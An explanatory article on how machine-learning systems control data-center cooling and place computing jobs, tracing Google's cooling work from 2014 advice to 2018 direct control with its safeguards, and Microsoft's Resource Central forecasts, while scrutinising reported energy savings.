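# Machine-learning control of hyperscale data-center cooling, scheduling and capacity

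## How data centers are cooled, scheduled and controlled

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta operate the largest ones, which the industry calls hyperscale. Since 2014, some of these companies have used machine-learning systems to run part of their sites' operations. These systems are software that derives its behavior from recorded data and not only from rules written by engineers. Some adjust cooling equipment. Others place computing jobs on servers, or forecast demand so that an operator can commit more of its machines and power without running out. How much control this software has over the infrastructure depends on details such as whether its commands reach a pump directly or pass through another program that can change them.

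### Where the heat goes

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, small fans inside the server pull cool air over the processors and memory and blow it out at the back. Racks of servers stand in rows, with their fronts facing a cold aisle and their backs facing a hot aisle. An air handler, a large cabinet containing fans and a coil of water pipes, draws in the hot air, cools it by passing it over the coil and returns it to the cold aisle. Lecture notes from Linköping University (2026) give typical temperatures of 12 to 14 °C at the coil, 16 to 20 °C for air leaving the unit and 18 to 22 °C for air reaching the servers.

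A chilled-water loop then carries the heat to the chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor uses a good deal of electricity to move heat from colder water to warmer water. A separate condenser-water loop takes the heat from the chiller's warm side to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes the same process for government sites.

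In cold or dry weather, a cooling tower can do all the cooling without the compressor. Engineers call this free cooling, although the pumps and fans still use power. The tower can cool its water no further than the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature evaporation can reach in the current air conditions, so free cooling works only when that temperature is low enough.

AI hardware has changed where cooling systems first capture heat. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits directly on a processor, which moves the point of heat capture closer to the electronics, according to Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer*. A coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, then passes the heat to the building's own water while keeping the processors' coolant in a closed circuit. CoolIT Systems' *Understanding Liquid Cooling* states that current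 AI processors cannot operate without liquid cooling. CoolIT sells liquid cooling, so its claim calls for some caution, but an August 2026 article by Meta also describes a shift toward liquid cooling. It describes a hall in Iowa where air alone cooled racks of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and adds that most of Meta's newest AI sites now use closed liquid loops.

Cooling plants differ so much from site to site that a controller trained on one learns little about the next. Some of Meta's plants use dry coolers, which are outdoor radiators with fans that don't evaporate water. In buildings without liquid pipework, the company installs racks with built-in pumps and heat exchangers. *AI and cooling* (Rahkonen, 2025) describes chilled-water systems that serve both air handlers and liquid-cooled racks. It also describes older systems that pumped water at a constant rate and sent the surplus around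 the air handlers through bypass valves, which mixed cold supply water with warm return water and wasted pumping energy.

Air stores little heat, so a hall that loses its cooling can overheat within minutes. Water tanks lengthen that time. An operator who wants a person to catch bad commands has to consider how much time that person would have before the hall overheats.

### PUE

The usual measure of a site's energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The ideal PUE is 1.0. A PUE of 2.0 means that for every watt that powers the servers, another watt goes to cooling, lighting and other overhead (Google, 2012).

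If a site's servers use 100 GWh in a year, its cooling uses 20 GWh, and its power conversion and lighting use 5 GWh, its PUE is 125 / 100 = 1.25. If a new controller then cuts the cooling energy from 20 to 14 GWh, the PUE falls to 1.19. A vendor could truthfully report the 6 GWh saving as 30% of cooling energy, 24% of overhead (6 of 25 GWh), or 4.8% of the site's total use (6 of 125 GWh). Vendors tend to quote the first figure, so interpreting a reported saving requires knowing which total the percentage refers to.

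In *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Google lists a fleet-wide power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 over twelve months in its 2026 table, and claims about 84% less overhead than an industry average of 1.56. That average is a little out of date. Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry every year, reports 1.52 in *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size. The size-weighted figure seems the fairer comparison for a hyperscale operator, and against it Google's overhead is still 75% lower.

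Google's history also shows that a falling PUE is weak evidence of what machine learning has achieved. The company's first published twelve-month figure was 1.21 in 2008, and it had fallen to about 1.14 by 2011. More than half of the improvement to today's 1.09 therefore came before Google had any machine-learned predictions for cooling. PUE also varies with the weather. The site in Storey County, Nevada, recorded 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.11 in the fourth, so a before-and-after comparison that ignores the season can easily show a false saving of that size.

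An operator can improve PUE without reducing overall resource use. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a survey of the twenty largest operators, points out that evaporating more water often lowers PUE. Servers' internal fans count as computing equipment, so slowing the air handlers and making those fans work harder shifts energy use from overhead to computing, which lowers PUE even if total energy use stays the same. Conversely, if more efficient servers in the example above cut computing energy from 100 to 90 GWh while overhead stayed at 25 GWh, the site would use less energy but its PUE would worsen to about 1.28.

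### Setpoints, PID controllers and the building management system

Server load and weather change all day, and valves and fans have to follow. The lowest layer of control consists of feedback loops. Each loop has a setpoint, which is a target value such as a water temperature, and a controller that adjusts the equipment until the sensor reading matches the target. The standard type is the PID controller. Its name comes from the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula:

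command = Kp × (present error) + Ki × (accumulated error) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

The error is the gap between the reading and the setpoint. Technicians usually tune the three constants, Kp, Ki and Kd, by hand. Suppose the air leaving an air handler should be at 18 °C and the sensor reads 20 °C. With Kp at 10 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the present error contributes 20 points. If the errors of the last few minutes add up to 10 degree-minutes and Ki is 2, the accumulated term contributes another 20. The air is already cooling by half a degree a minute, so with Kd at 8 the rate term subtracts 4. The chilled-water valve therefore opens to 36%. The accumulated term removes small errors that would otherwise persist, and the rate term keeps the loop from overshooting.

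A PID controller doesn't account for what neighboring controllers are doing. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a large Google data center with many dozens of air handlers, each under its own controller. On their own, the controllers could settle into a state where some air handlers did little work and others ran at full capacity to compensate. Google added a layer of software that used hand-written heuristics to rebalance them.

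The building management system sits above the loops. This on-site software runs the cooling equipment and checks commands before passing them on. Its rules, called a sequence of operations, determine when each machine starts and stops and which setpoints it gets. A data center at NLR, a US national laboratory, removes heat by a simple rule that makes the plant's behavior predictable. NLR's *Data Center Cooling System* explains that heat first warms the building's offices and laboratories. Once they need no more, a dry cooler removes what it can, temperatures permitting, and the cooling towers remove the rest.

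A learned controller can operate at different levels of this control hierarchy. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane in two commercial facilities. The learned system sent setpoints and on/off commands to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before sending it to the equipment. Ordinary closed-loop controllers then adjusted the equipment to meet the setpoints. Lazic and colleagues' program worked at a lower level, replacing the PID controllers and computing fan speeds and valve openings directly, which leaves fewer layers between a wrong prediction and the equipment.

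### Hand-written rules and their alternatives

Luo and colleagues show why the rules are hard to write by plotting one plant's power use on days with similar weather. Running two chillers took more energy than running one at a cooling load of around 200 tons (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. A hand-written rule would start the second chiller at a fixed load, say 500 tons. But the right threshold changes with the weather, the dirt that builds up in the heat exchangers, and other settings. For example, running the tower fans harder uses more fan power but makes the condenser water colder, which lets the chillers use less. With a dozen such settings, nobody can work out the best combination for every condition beforehand, so engineers pick values that are safe and reasonably good.

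A learned predictor replaces the guess about what a setting will do. Engineers fit a model to past records, and the model then uses the present conditions and a proposed setting to estimate a result, such as the plant's energy use over the next hour. The choice is left to a person, who can compare the estimates for one chiller and for two, or to a search program, which can try thousands of settings and keep the one with the lowest estimated energy use. The model is limited by the records it was fitted to. If the old rule always started the second chiller at 500 tons, the records contain no case of it starting at 400, so the model's estimate for that case is an extrapolation.

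Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximize a reward accumulated over time. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, the reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used, so lower use meant a higher reward. In the textbook form, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and discounts later rewards. Later steps matter because starting a chiller uses energy now but may save energy for hours. The system improves by trying actions that the old rules never took, which can go wrong in a working plant. Meta says its engineers avoid experimenting on live sites by training in a simulator of the building, an approach that depends on how accurate the simulator is.

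Model-predictive control plans its actions during operation. Lazic and colleagues' controller used a linear model to predict temperatures and air pressures from the last five readings, taken 30 seconds apart. An optimizer then searched for the sequence of fan speeds and valve openings that minimized the squared distance from the setpoints plus a penalty for using the fans and valves. The controller carried out only the first action, then took new readings and planned again 30 seconds later, so model errors had little time to build up. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning partly because model-predictive control needs a detailed physics model for each building, which someone has to write and maintain. This objection is weaker against Lazic and colleagues' controller than against traditional ones, because they learned its model from a few hours of small random changes to the controls.

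The names of these techniques overlap in practice, so they are a poor guide to what the software may do. Lazic and colleagues call their work an application of reinforcement learning, and a search over a predictor's estimates can look much like either method.

### Jobs, machines and stranded resources

The cluster scheduler, the computing counterpart of the cooling controller, is the software that decides which machine runs each job. Google's is called Borg. *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2025) treats the whole data center as one computer, in which the scheduler does roughly what an operating system does on a laptop.

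Each job requests a certain number of processor cores and a certain amount of memory. The scheduler rules out machines that lack room, scores the rest, and places the job on the machine with the best score. The scoring rule matters a great deal, even though it may be only a short formula. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, later found one such formula for Borg.

In a simple example, two machines each have 16 cores and 64 GB of memory, and four jobs are waiting. Two of the jobs are compute-heavy and need 8 cores and 8 GB each. The other two are memory-heavy and need 4 cores and 32 GB each. All four fit whether the scheduler puts similar jobs on the same machine or mixes them.

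| Placement | Free on machine A | Free on machine B | Further jobs of 4 cores and 16 GB that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both computation jobs on A, both memory jobs on B | 0 cores, 48 GB | 8 cores, 0 GB | 0 |
| One job of each kind on each machine | 4 cores, 24 GB | 4 cores, 24 GB | 2 |

Each row has a total of 8 cores and 48 GB of memory free. In the upper row, a job that needs both cores and memory can't use any of it, because A has no free cores and B has no free memory. Operators call capacity that they have paid for but cannot sell for this reason stranded resources.

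With four jobs and two machines, the answer is obvious. A real scheduler has to place jobs as they arrive, without information about which jobs will come next or when the running ones will end, and moving a job that has already started can mean interrupting it. A forecast of how long a job will run is therefore useful when the scheduler places it.

### Three decisions about capacity

When a company says that AI "manages capacity", it could mean any of three decisions, which differ in who makes them and how fast.

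Placing jobs is the scheduler's work. It happens within seconds, and no person could approve each case.

Operators set limits on how much power and computing capacity to promise from their existing equipment. A hall with a 10 MW supply can run 20,000 servers rated at 500 W each if they all draw their full rating. If records show that the servers together never draw more than 80% of their ratings, the operator could install 25,000, provided that a safeguard slows the servers or stops jobs if the total draw approaches 10 MW. Operators can also promise more processor time and memory than they have, because many customers request more than they use. They can use forecasts to set these limits, but a bad forecast can leave customers short of computing resources or trip a breaker.

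Buying or building more data-center capacity takes months or years and involves budgets, land, grid connections and approvals. Software may forecast demand, and people can come to rely heavily on its forecasts, but these inform a finance committee's decision rather than directly control a machine.

Decisions about cooling, scheduling and capacity affect each other. Reducing stranded memory means fewer new servers are needed next year, and a tight power limit can prevent a scheduler from filling free machines. Even so, evidence that a learned system makes one of these decisions well, or without supervision, is weak evidence that one can do the same for the other two.

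### Five questions about authority

From here on, a system's authority means what it may change, within what range, how often and with whose approval, and who or what can override it.

In the plants described by Luo and colleagues, the control system could change setpoints and switch some equipment on or off, but it could not change the order in which the chillers rotated over a period of weeks. It acted every five minutes, and no person approved the individual commands. The building management system could modify any command or return to its own rules.

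Cooling controllers operate under two kinds of limits. An action constraint limits the command itself, such as by requiring a water setpoint to stay between two temperatures, and simple code can enforce it with certainty. An observation constraint limits a measured result, such as the temperature in the cold aisle. No controller can guarantee that result, because it also depends on weather and load. The controller can only predict which commands will keep the reading within bounds, and the prediction may be wrong. A company that says its system operates "within safe limits" may mean either kind.

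An advisory system recommends settings that a person applies or rejects, while under direct control the settings take effect without a person approving each one. The difference can be small in practice, since an operator who accepts every recommendation for a year provides hardly any check, and direct control inside a narrow range may let the software change very little. Overriding the learned system is useful only if something else can then run the plant competently. In cooling this is normally a fallback controller, the rule-based control that takes over when the learned system is off or has failed.

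Every system described below is judged by these five questions. Google's 2018 cooling controller, for example, differed from the company's earlier tool mainly in whether a person had to approve its actions.

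## 2014 to 2018: Google's cooling moves from advice to direct control

Google's earlier tool grew out of Jim Gao's *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, a white paper the company released in May 2014. Gao was a mechanical engineer on Google's data-center team. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) calls the work a "20 percent project", Google's term for time that employees may spend outside their job descriptions. Joe Kava, who ran the company's data centers, had a practical reason to take an interest because the fleet's average PUE, though down to 1.12 in 2013, was improving more slowly, and his teams had already made the obvious improvements.

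### Predicting PUE from 19 readings

Gao argued that standard engineering formulas predict a whole plant's efficiency poorly, because changing one setting shifts the load on many other machines. He therefore fitted a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights, to the plant's records.

The network had 19 inputs. Two measured the computing load, six described the weather (including wind direction), and eleven described the cooling plant, including the number of chillers running, the average pump speeds and the setpoint for water leaving the cooling towers. Gao left out the cold-aisle temperature, reasoning that it mostly follows from the water setpoints, which were already inputs.

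Between the inputs and the predicted PUE sat five layers of 50 nodes each. A node adds up the outputs of the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over hundreds or thousands of rounds to reduce this cost:

J(θ) = (1/2m) × (Σ (predicted PUE − actual PUE)² + λ Σ θ²)

Here m is the number of samples and θ stands for the weights. The second sum penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit noise, and λ (0.001 in this case) sets the strength of the penalty.

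Gao had 184,435 samples taken five minutes apart, covering nearly two years of operation. He trained on 70% of them and kept the rest for checking and testing. On the test samples, the predictions differed from the actual PUE by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Kava told the public that the models were 99.6% accurate. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the models look better than they were. PUE can't fall below 1, so a site at 1.10 has only 0.10 of overhead to predict, and an error of 0.004 is 4% of that. At a site whose PUE moved between 1.10 and 1.14, a constant guess of 1.12 would always be at least 98% accurate.

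The test was also easier than it looks. Gao shuffled the samples before splitting them 70/30, so that neither set would lean toward older or newer data. As a result, about 91% of the test samples were taken five minutes before or after a training sample, and weather and load barely change in five minutes. The result shows that the network could estimate PUE at missing points within the two years of data, but it is much weaker evidence that the network could predict the following summer or the effect of settings nobody had tried. Gao warned that accuracy may drop where data are sparse, and the network's errors did grow at PUE values above 1.14, which the site rarely reached.

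His trials on running plants are better evidence. In one, the team raised the temperature of the water going to the server floor by 3 °F (about 1.7 °C), and the model predicted that PUE would fall by about 0.005. Gao compared three weeks at the new temperature with a year and a half at the old one, keeping only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. When the cooling towers worked alone, average PUE fell by about the predicted amount. When the chillers were running it didn't fall, because chillers start only once the towers are at full capacity. The gain was hardly larger than the model's average error, so Gao had to average over weeks of data to see it.

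The model also helped find faults. Actual PUE at some sites ran 0.02 to 0.1 above the prediction, and local teams traced the gap to natural-gas meters that reported in the wrong units. In a third case, electrical work forced a site to move about 40% of its server traffic elsewhere for several days. Staff used simulations to help pick new plant settings, which cut PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous configuration. Gao credits "local expertise" as well as the model, so not all of the reduction can be attributed to machine learning.

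He also varied the model's inputs one at a time to see which ones mattered. The heat content of the outside air had the largest effect, followed by the server load, and a cooling operator controls neither. Running more towers lowered PUE because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two towers at half speed each use an eighth of full fan power, so together they use a quarter of what one tower uses at full speed.

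The software had no authority over the plant. "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," Kava said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* (2014). The model ran on a single server. By November, he and Gao were claiming larger results at an industry conference. According to the blog post *Google's Focus on Performance improves Data Center PUE 8 - 25%* (2014), new settings had cut cooling energy by 8% to 25%, averaging 15%, and the software still had no autonomous control. Gao said at the conference that the team had picked its first site because it had the cleanest data.

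### The 2016 advisory system

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Gao watched the match and wrote to Mustafa Suleyman at DeepMind to propose treating a cooling plant as another game, with PUE as the score. He tells the story in Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. His recollections are useful for how people worked with the system, but he has an interest in it looking successful because he gave the interview as head of Phaidra, which sells this kind of control.

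Evans and Gao (2016) described the result that July in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. While the 2014 network estimated PUE for a given set of readings, the new system predicted average PUE over a future period using an ensemble, which is several networks trained for the same prediction. Two more ensembles predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour to test the PUE model's recommendations.

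The system handled observation constraints by testing recommendations against predicted temperatures. For example, if the PUE ensemble predicted that switching off a chiller would lower PUE, but the temperature ensemble predicted that the hall would then pass its limit in 40 minutes, the recommendation would fail the test. Evans and Gao don't explain how the system generated candidate settings.

People carried out the advice by hand. Gao recalls standing with plant operators at a Google site in Iowa, looking at recommendations that all of them thought were wrong. They tried the settings anyway and saw energy use drop. Gao tells this as a story about machine creativity, but it also shows how human approval worked as a safeguard. The operators couldn't judge the recommendations by reading them, as expert review would require, but they could watch the results and undo the changes.

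To measure the saving, the team switched the recommendations on and off at a live data center. Evans and Gao published a graph of what they call a typical day, in which PUE drops soon after the recommendations are switched on and jumps back after they are switched off. This is a much better design than comparing one year with the next, because the building and equipment stay the same and the weather changes little. But they show only one day, and they don't give the number of test days or any figures for weather or server load. They also describe the saving as "up to 40 percent" in one place and "consistently" 40 percent in another. Gao has since said that the pilot covered a couple of data centers.

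Google claimed that the system cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead by 15%. If a 40% cut in cooling energy reduced the whole overhead by 15%, cooling must have been 15 / 40 = 37.5% of the overhead, a share Google did not state. The rest was electrical losses and other non-cooling uses, which the system didn't affect.

Converting that to a share of the site's energy requires the site's PUE, which Google did not publish. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling gives a fleet average of 1.12 for 2016, which the table below uses only as an illustration.

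| Energy, with computing set at 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cooling | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Other overhead | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Whole site | 112.0 | 110.2 |

The saving is 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of the site's energy, far less than the 40% cut in cooling energy. PUE falls from 1.12 to about 1.10. A less efficient site with a PUE of 1.20 would have saved 2.5%. For a site that draws a steady 100 MW, 1.6% is about 14 GWh a year, which is enough to save a meaningful amount of money.

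The figures changed as others repeated them. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% cut in "overall energy usage". In the illustration, all overhead, including cooling and electrical losses, makes up less than 11% of the site's energy, so even eliminating it would not save 15%.

The baseline for the 40% is also unclear. If the test site had already adopted settings from the 2014 model, the new saving came on top of the old one. If it hadn't, the 40% may include gains that the simpler model could have produced. Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining their method, which might have settled the question. In 2022, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, still cited a company blog post for the data-center system.

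### Why operators asked for direct control

The operators who approved the system's recommendations pushed to remove the approval step. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators had learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that following them took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

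Gao said in his Sequoia Capital interview that operators were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions to type in. That schedule means up to 96 sets of instructions a day, and few people would keep examining each one closely. The human review that direct control replaced had therefore probably already become less careful.

More basically, the engineers also doubted whether software in the cloud could run heavy machinery at all. Gao describes standing in a 90 MW data center when a colleague submitted a code change from a laptop and a chiller the size of a bus started up next to them. This showed that remote commands could reach the equipment, but the engineers still had the harder problem of making sure that only sensible commands reached it.

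### How the 2018 controller worked

Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The cloud software takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that break its safety constraints and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
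4. It sends the chosen actions to the data center.
5. The local control system checks them against its own constraints and carries them out.

There are billions of possible combinations. In the interview, Gao gives the simplified example of ten pumps with ten speeds each, which can run in ten billion ways.

Google listed eight safety mechanisms. They make more sense arranged by the moment at which they act.

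| When it acts | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| While the software chooses | Uncertainty estimation: it drops actions in which it has low confidence |
| Before a command takes effect | Two-layer verification: the cloud software and the site each check the command |
| During operation | Continuous monitoring for broken safety constraints |
| During operation | Constant communication between the cloud and the site |
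| On leaving AI control | Automatic failover to a neutral state if the AI system breaks a constraint |
| On leaving AI control | Smooth transfer, to prevent sudden changes in the plant |
| On leaving AI control | Rules and heuristics that take over as a backup |
| At any time | Human override, which supersedes any AI action |

The permitted range for water temperature is an action constraint, and verification can stop a command outside that range at two points. The cloud software checks the command against a list that operators write, and the site applies its own limits whatever the cloud has approved.

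A command that is inside the allowed range but wrong for current conditions is harder to stop. A setpoint that suits a cool morning can pass both checks on a hot afternoon. The next safeguard is the temperature prediction and the software's confidence in it, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, for example when a sensor drifts. After that comes monitoring, but Gamble and Gao say the automatic failover starts once the system has violated a constraint, so some reading has already passed its limit by then. The harm depends on how far that limit is from real danger and how quickly the backup rules can bring the plant back. Gamble and Gao give neither figure, and they don't say what the "neutral state" is.

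The backup rules, which serve as the fallback controller, had been in use for years but had never had to take over a plant running on settings chosen by a neural network. This is presumably why the list includes a smooth transfer.

Google narrowed the system's operating range when it removed the approval step. The 2018 controller could act up to 288 times a day, but within a smaller range than Google considered possible. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately put safety and reliability first, accepted smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gao says that the pilot, by contrast, had worked within exactly the limits that engineers had already set, including how quickly a chiller may switch on and off. Press coverage tended to miss the narrower range. Electronics Cooling repeated the claim that Google had "effectively ceded control of its data centers",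 though it added that an engineer could step in.

### From 12% to about 30%

Google measured the results in kilowatts per ton, the electricity needed for each ton of cooling. Gamble and Gao report a 12% improvement over the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30% nine months later. A 30% improvement would take a plant from 0.50 kW per ton to 0.35. At the illustrative site used earlier, with an unchanged cooling load, using 30% less cooling energy would save about 1.2% of the site's total energy.

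They attribute the climb to learning from more data, and their graph shows the number of training examples rising from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. But the performance line is a trailing twelve-month figure. If its early points included months from before the launch, the line would have kept improving as those months dropped out, even if the controller had not improved. Monthly figures would resolve this, but Google didn't publish any. It is also unclear what counts as a training example. A site that takes a snapshot every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, so almost 70 million new examples in under a year can't simply be snapshots from a handful of sites.

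The 40% figure from 2016 and the 30% figure from 2018 are not directly comparable, because the first comes from switching advice on and off at a pilot site and the second from a comparison with past performance across several sites. The narrower range may explain part of the difference, but these figures can't show how much.

The operators' observations are in some ways more convincing than the percentages. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-center operator, said that the system learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which cut the energy needed for cooling inside the building. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he added. In the 2014 trial, Gao's team had saved energy by making the water warmer. Both approaches can be right because the best water temperature depends on the season, the load and which machines are running, which a fixed rule has trouble accounting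 for. Another surprise, which Gao mentions in Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, was that the system sometimes reduced the flow of water that carries heat away, where conventional practice would have increased it.

### What Google did not publish

The public account of the 2018 system is a blog post of a few pages. It omits the number and names of the sites, the equipment under control, the limits on each setting, absolute energy figures and how Google adjusted the baseline for weather. The most serious gap for judging the system's authority is that the post does not report how often operators overrode it or how often it failed over to the old rules. A list of safeguards does not show whether operators use an override every week or have never used it.

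The post alone doesn't even make the method clear. Gamble and Gao never call it reinforcement learning, although Gao has done so since, and the fullest description of a related algorithm is in Luo and colleagues' paper on commercial buildings. They write that their system, unlike Google's, controlled multiple chillers, and that demand in a Google data center tends to be fairly stable. Both points suggest that Google's plants were easier to control.

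Google has described the number of sites only as "multiple". Gao told Trellis in 2018 that the system was live in multiple data centers and that the company planned to add more. Google's *Environmental Report 2019* repeats the blog post almost word for word, at a time when the company owned and operated 15 data centers. Google does not appear to have given a count since then, or to have said whether it ever widened the operating range.

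Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google deployed DeepMind's networks across its global fleet beginning in 2016, and that they improved overall PUE by 15%. Google's own statements from 2016 to 2019 don't support the claim of a fleet-wide deployment. They describe a pilot and then "multiple" sites. The 15% figure can't be right for a fleet with a PUE of 1.12, because it would put PUE at 0.95, below the theoretical minimum of 1.0.

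The average PUE of Google's fleet fell from 1.12 in 2013 to 1.11 in 2018. If every site had cut its overhead by 15%, the average would have reached about 1.10. The smaller drop is consistent with a limited rollout, but Google was also adding sites and changing equipment in those years, which could explain it too.

### A separate experiment on the server floor

In the same year, Lazic and colleagues, a different group at Google, published much fuller results from another part of the cooling system. Their model-predictive controller set the fans and valves of the air handlers on one large server floor, but did not control the chillers or towers.

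The linear model behind it fits on one line, with t counted in 30-second steps:

x(t) = A₁x(t−1) + … + A₅x(t−5) + B₁u(t−1) + … + B₅u(t−5) + Cd(t−1)

The vector x holds the temperatures and pressures, and u holds the fan speeds and valve openings. The vector d holds conditions the controller can't change, namely the servers' power use and the temperature of the water arriving at the air handlers. The matrices A, B and C determine how strongly each past value affects the next reading. Learning the model means estimating these matrices.

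With many dozens of air handlers, estimating the full matrices would take far too much data, so Lazic and colleagues used the floor plan to simplify them. They let each cold-aisle temperature depend only on equipment in up to three nearby aisles, and they reused the same coefficients wherever the layout repeated. The physics isn't linear, but a linear approximation was good enough within the narrow range of conditions in which a server floor operates.

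To collect data, Lazic and colleagues varied every fan and valve setting at random for three hours, about 360 steps. At each step, the software added a small random change to the current setting and kept the result within a permitted range. That range came from past operation of the data-center floor, and a cap on the size of each change protected the hardware. A peer reviewer asked whether they also monitored temperatures at critical points during this phase. The published paper describes only the limits on the controls, known as action constraints, and mentions no automatic fallback.

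Random exploration produced better training data than normal operation did. Lazic and colleagues trained a second model on a week of records from the old PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. Under comparable conditions, the controller using this model cost about 7% more to run than the one using the exploration data (117.9 against 110.2 on their index of fan-power and water costs). The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model fitted to their records may learn the offset but little about what happens when a valve opens further. A third model, trained on three hours in which the software always took the action it predicted would be best, did worst, at 140.4.

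Gao's 2014 network and the 2016 ensembles also learned from historical records, so they ran the same risk.

In the comparison, the learned controller ran for one day and the PID controllers for a week, with the same kind of temperature target. Lazic and colleagues kept only the readings close to target, about 74% of the data for each, and sorted them by conditions.

| Incoming water | Server load | Cost, old controllers | Cost, learned controller | Difference |
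|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or cooler | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| 20.5 °C or cooler | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The learned controller cost less to run than the old ones when the servers were heavily loaded, but more when the water was cool and the load was light. The average saving therefore depends on how many hours a site spends under each set of conditions, and a lightly used hall in a cold climate might gain nothing.

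The 18% also refers to an index, not to money. The index squares the fan and valve settings, which exaggerates the cost of running equipment hard. In dollars, the learned controller cost 6% less than the old ones in this test. A version that regulated the cold aisle directly, and could let temperatures and pressures run slightly higher, cost 9.3% less. The paper's estimate of about 9% comes from this second version, so roughly a third of the saving came from changing the controller's targets. The estimate covers only the cost of cooling on the server floor, excluding the chillers and towers, and Lazic and colleagues say that a more precise figure would require longer experiments.

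A reviewer asked for a comparison with DeepMind's work. In the published paper, Lazic and colleagues call their task complementary to DeepMind's and don't attempt a comparison, so nobody outside Google can say which approach saved more relative to its risk. For the cool, quiet hours, they suggest learning several linear models so that the controller could switch between them as conditions change.

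## 2017 to 2022: predictions enter cloud schedulers

While Google was automating its cooling plants, it and Microsoft were adding predictions to the software that allocates computing capacity. Customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rent virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and the customer chooses how many cores and how much memory it gets. Google's own engineers make similar requests for the jobs they run on Borg. Both groups ask for more than they use because a program that runs short of cores or memory may slow down or crash.

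An operator can recover the idle capacity by making the requests more accurate. It can also oversubscribe, which means promising more capacity than a server has. Oversubscribing processor cores is fairly safe, because programs can take turns on a core and all run a little slower. Oversubscribing memory is riskier, because once a server's memory is full, the operating system has to move data somewhere slower or kill a program.

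### Resource Central: forecasts for other software

*Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) is a detailed study of Azure's virtual machines, including how long they last, how many a customer starts together and how much capacity they consume. The prediction service of the same name uses these patterns to make forecasts. As of 2019, it fitted new models daily to records from Azure's servers and virtual machines. Most were gradient-boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

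When another program, such as the scheduler, needs a forecast, it sends the service the available details of the new virtual machine, including which customer subscription it belongs to. The service returns a range, such as average processor use between 25% and 49%, and a confidence score. The forecasts work because a customer's new virtual machines tend to behave like its earlier ones. The most informative input is the share of the same subscription's earlier virtual machines that fell into each range.

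Microsoft trained the models on three weeks of Azure records and tested them on the fourth, a stricter test than Gao's shuffled split. The models predicted the correct range 74% of the time for lifetime and up to 87% for other quantities. A simple rule that repeated whatever was most common in the customer's last deployment was right 54% to 81% of the time. The models predicted average processor use more accurately for new customers (92%) than for established ones (81%), perhaps because new customers try out the service in similar ways.

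About one lifetime forecast in four was therefore wrong, and the harm depends on how the scheduler uses the forecast. If a server is due for maintenance on Friday, the scheduler can still give it a new virtual machine on Wednesday if that machine is forecast to last only a few hours. If the virtual machine is still running on Friday, Azure has to move it to another server while it runs, which briefly interrupts it. Later schedulers, such as Google's LAVA, revise their lifetime forecasts as a virtual machine runs.

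Suppose a 16-core server receives virtual machines that each request 4 cores. Without oversubscription, it holds four of them. If the service predicts that each will peak at 25% to 49% of its request, engineers must choose which value in that range the scheduler uses, so the same prediction can support a cautious policy or a reckless one. Using the top of the range, about 2 cores each, lets the scheduler place eight machines. The middle allows ten, and the bottom, 1 core each, allows sixteen.

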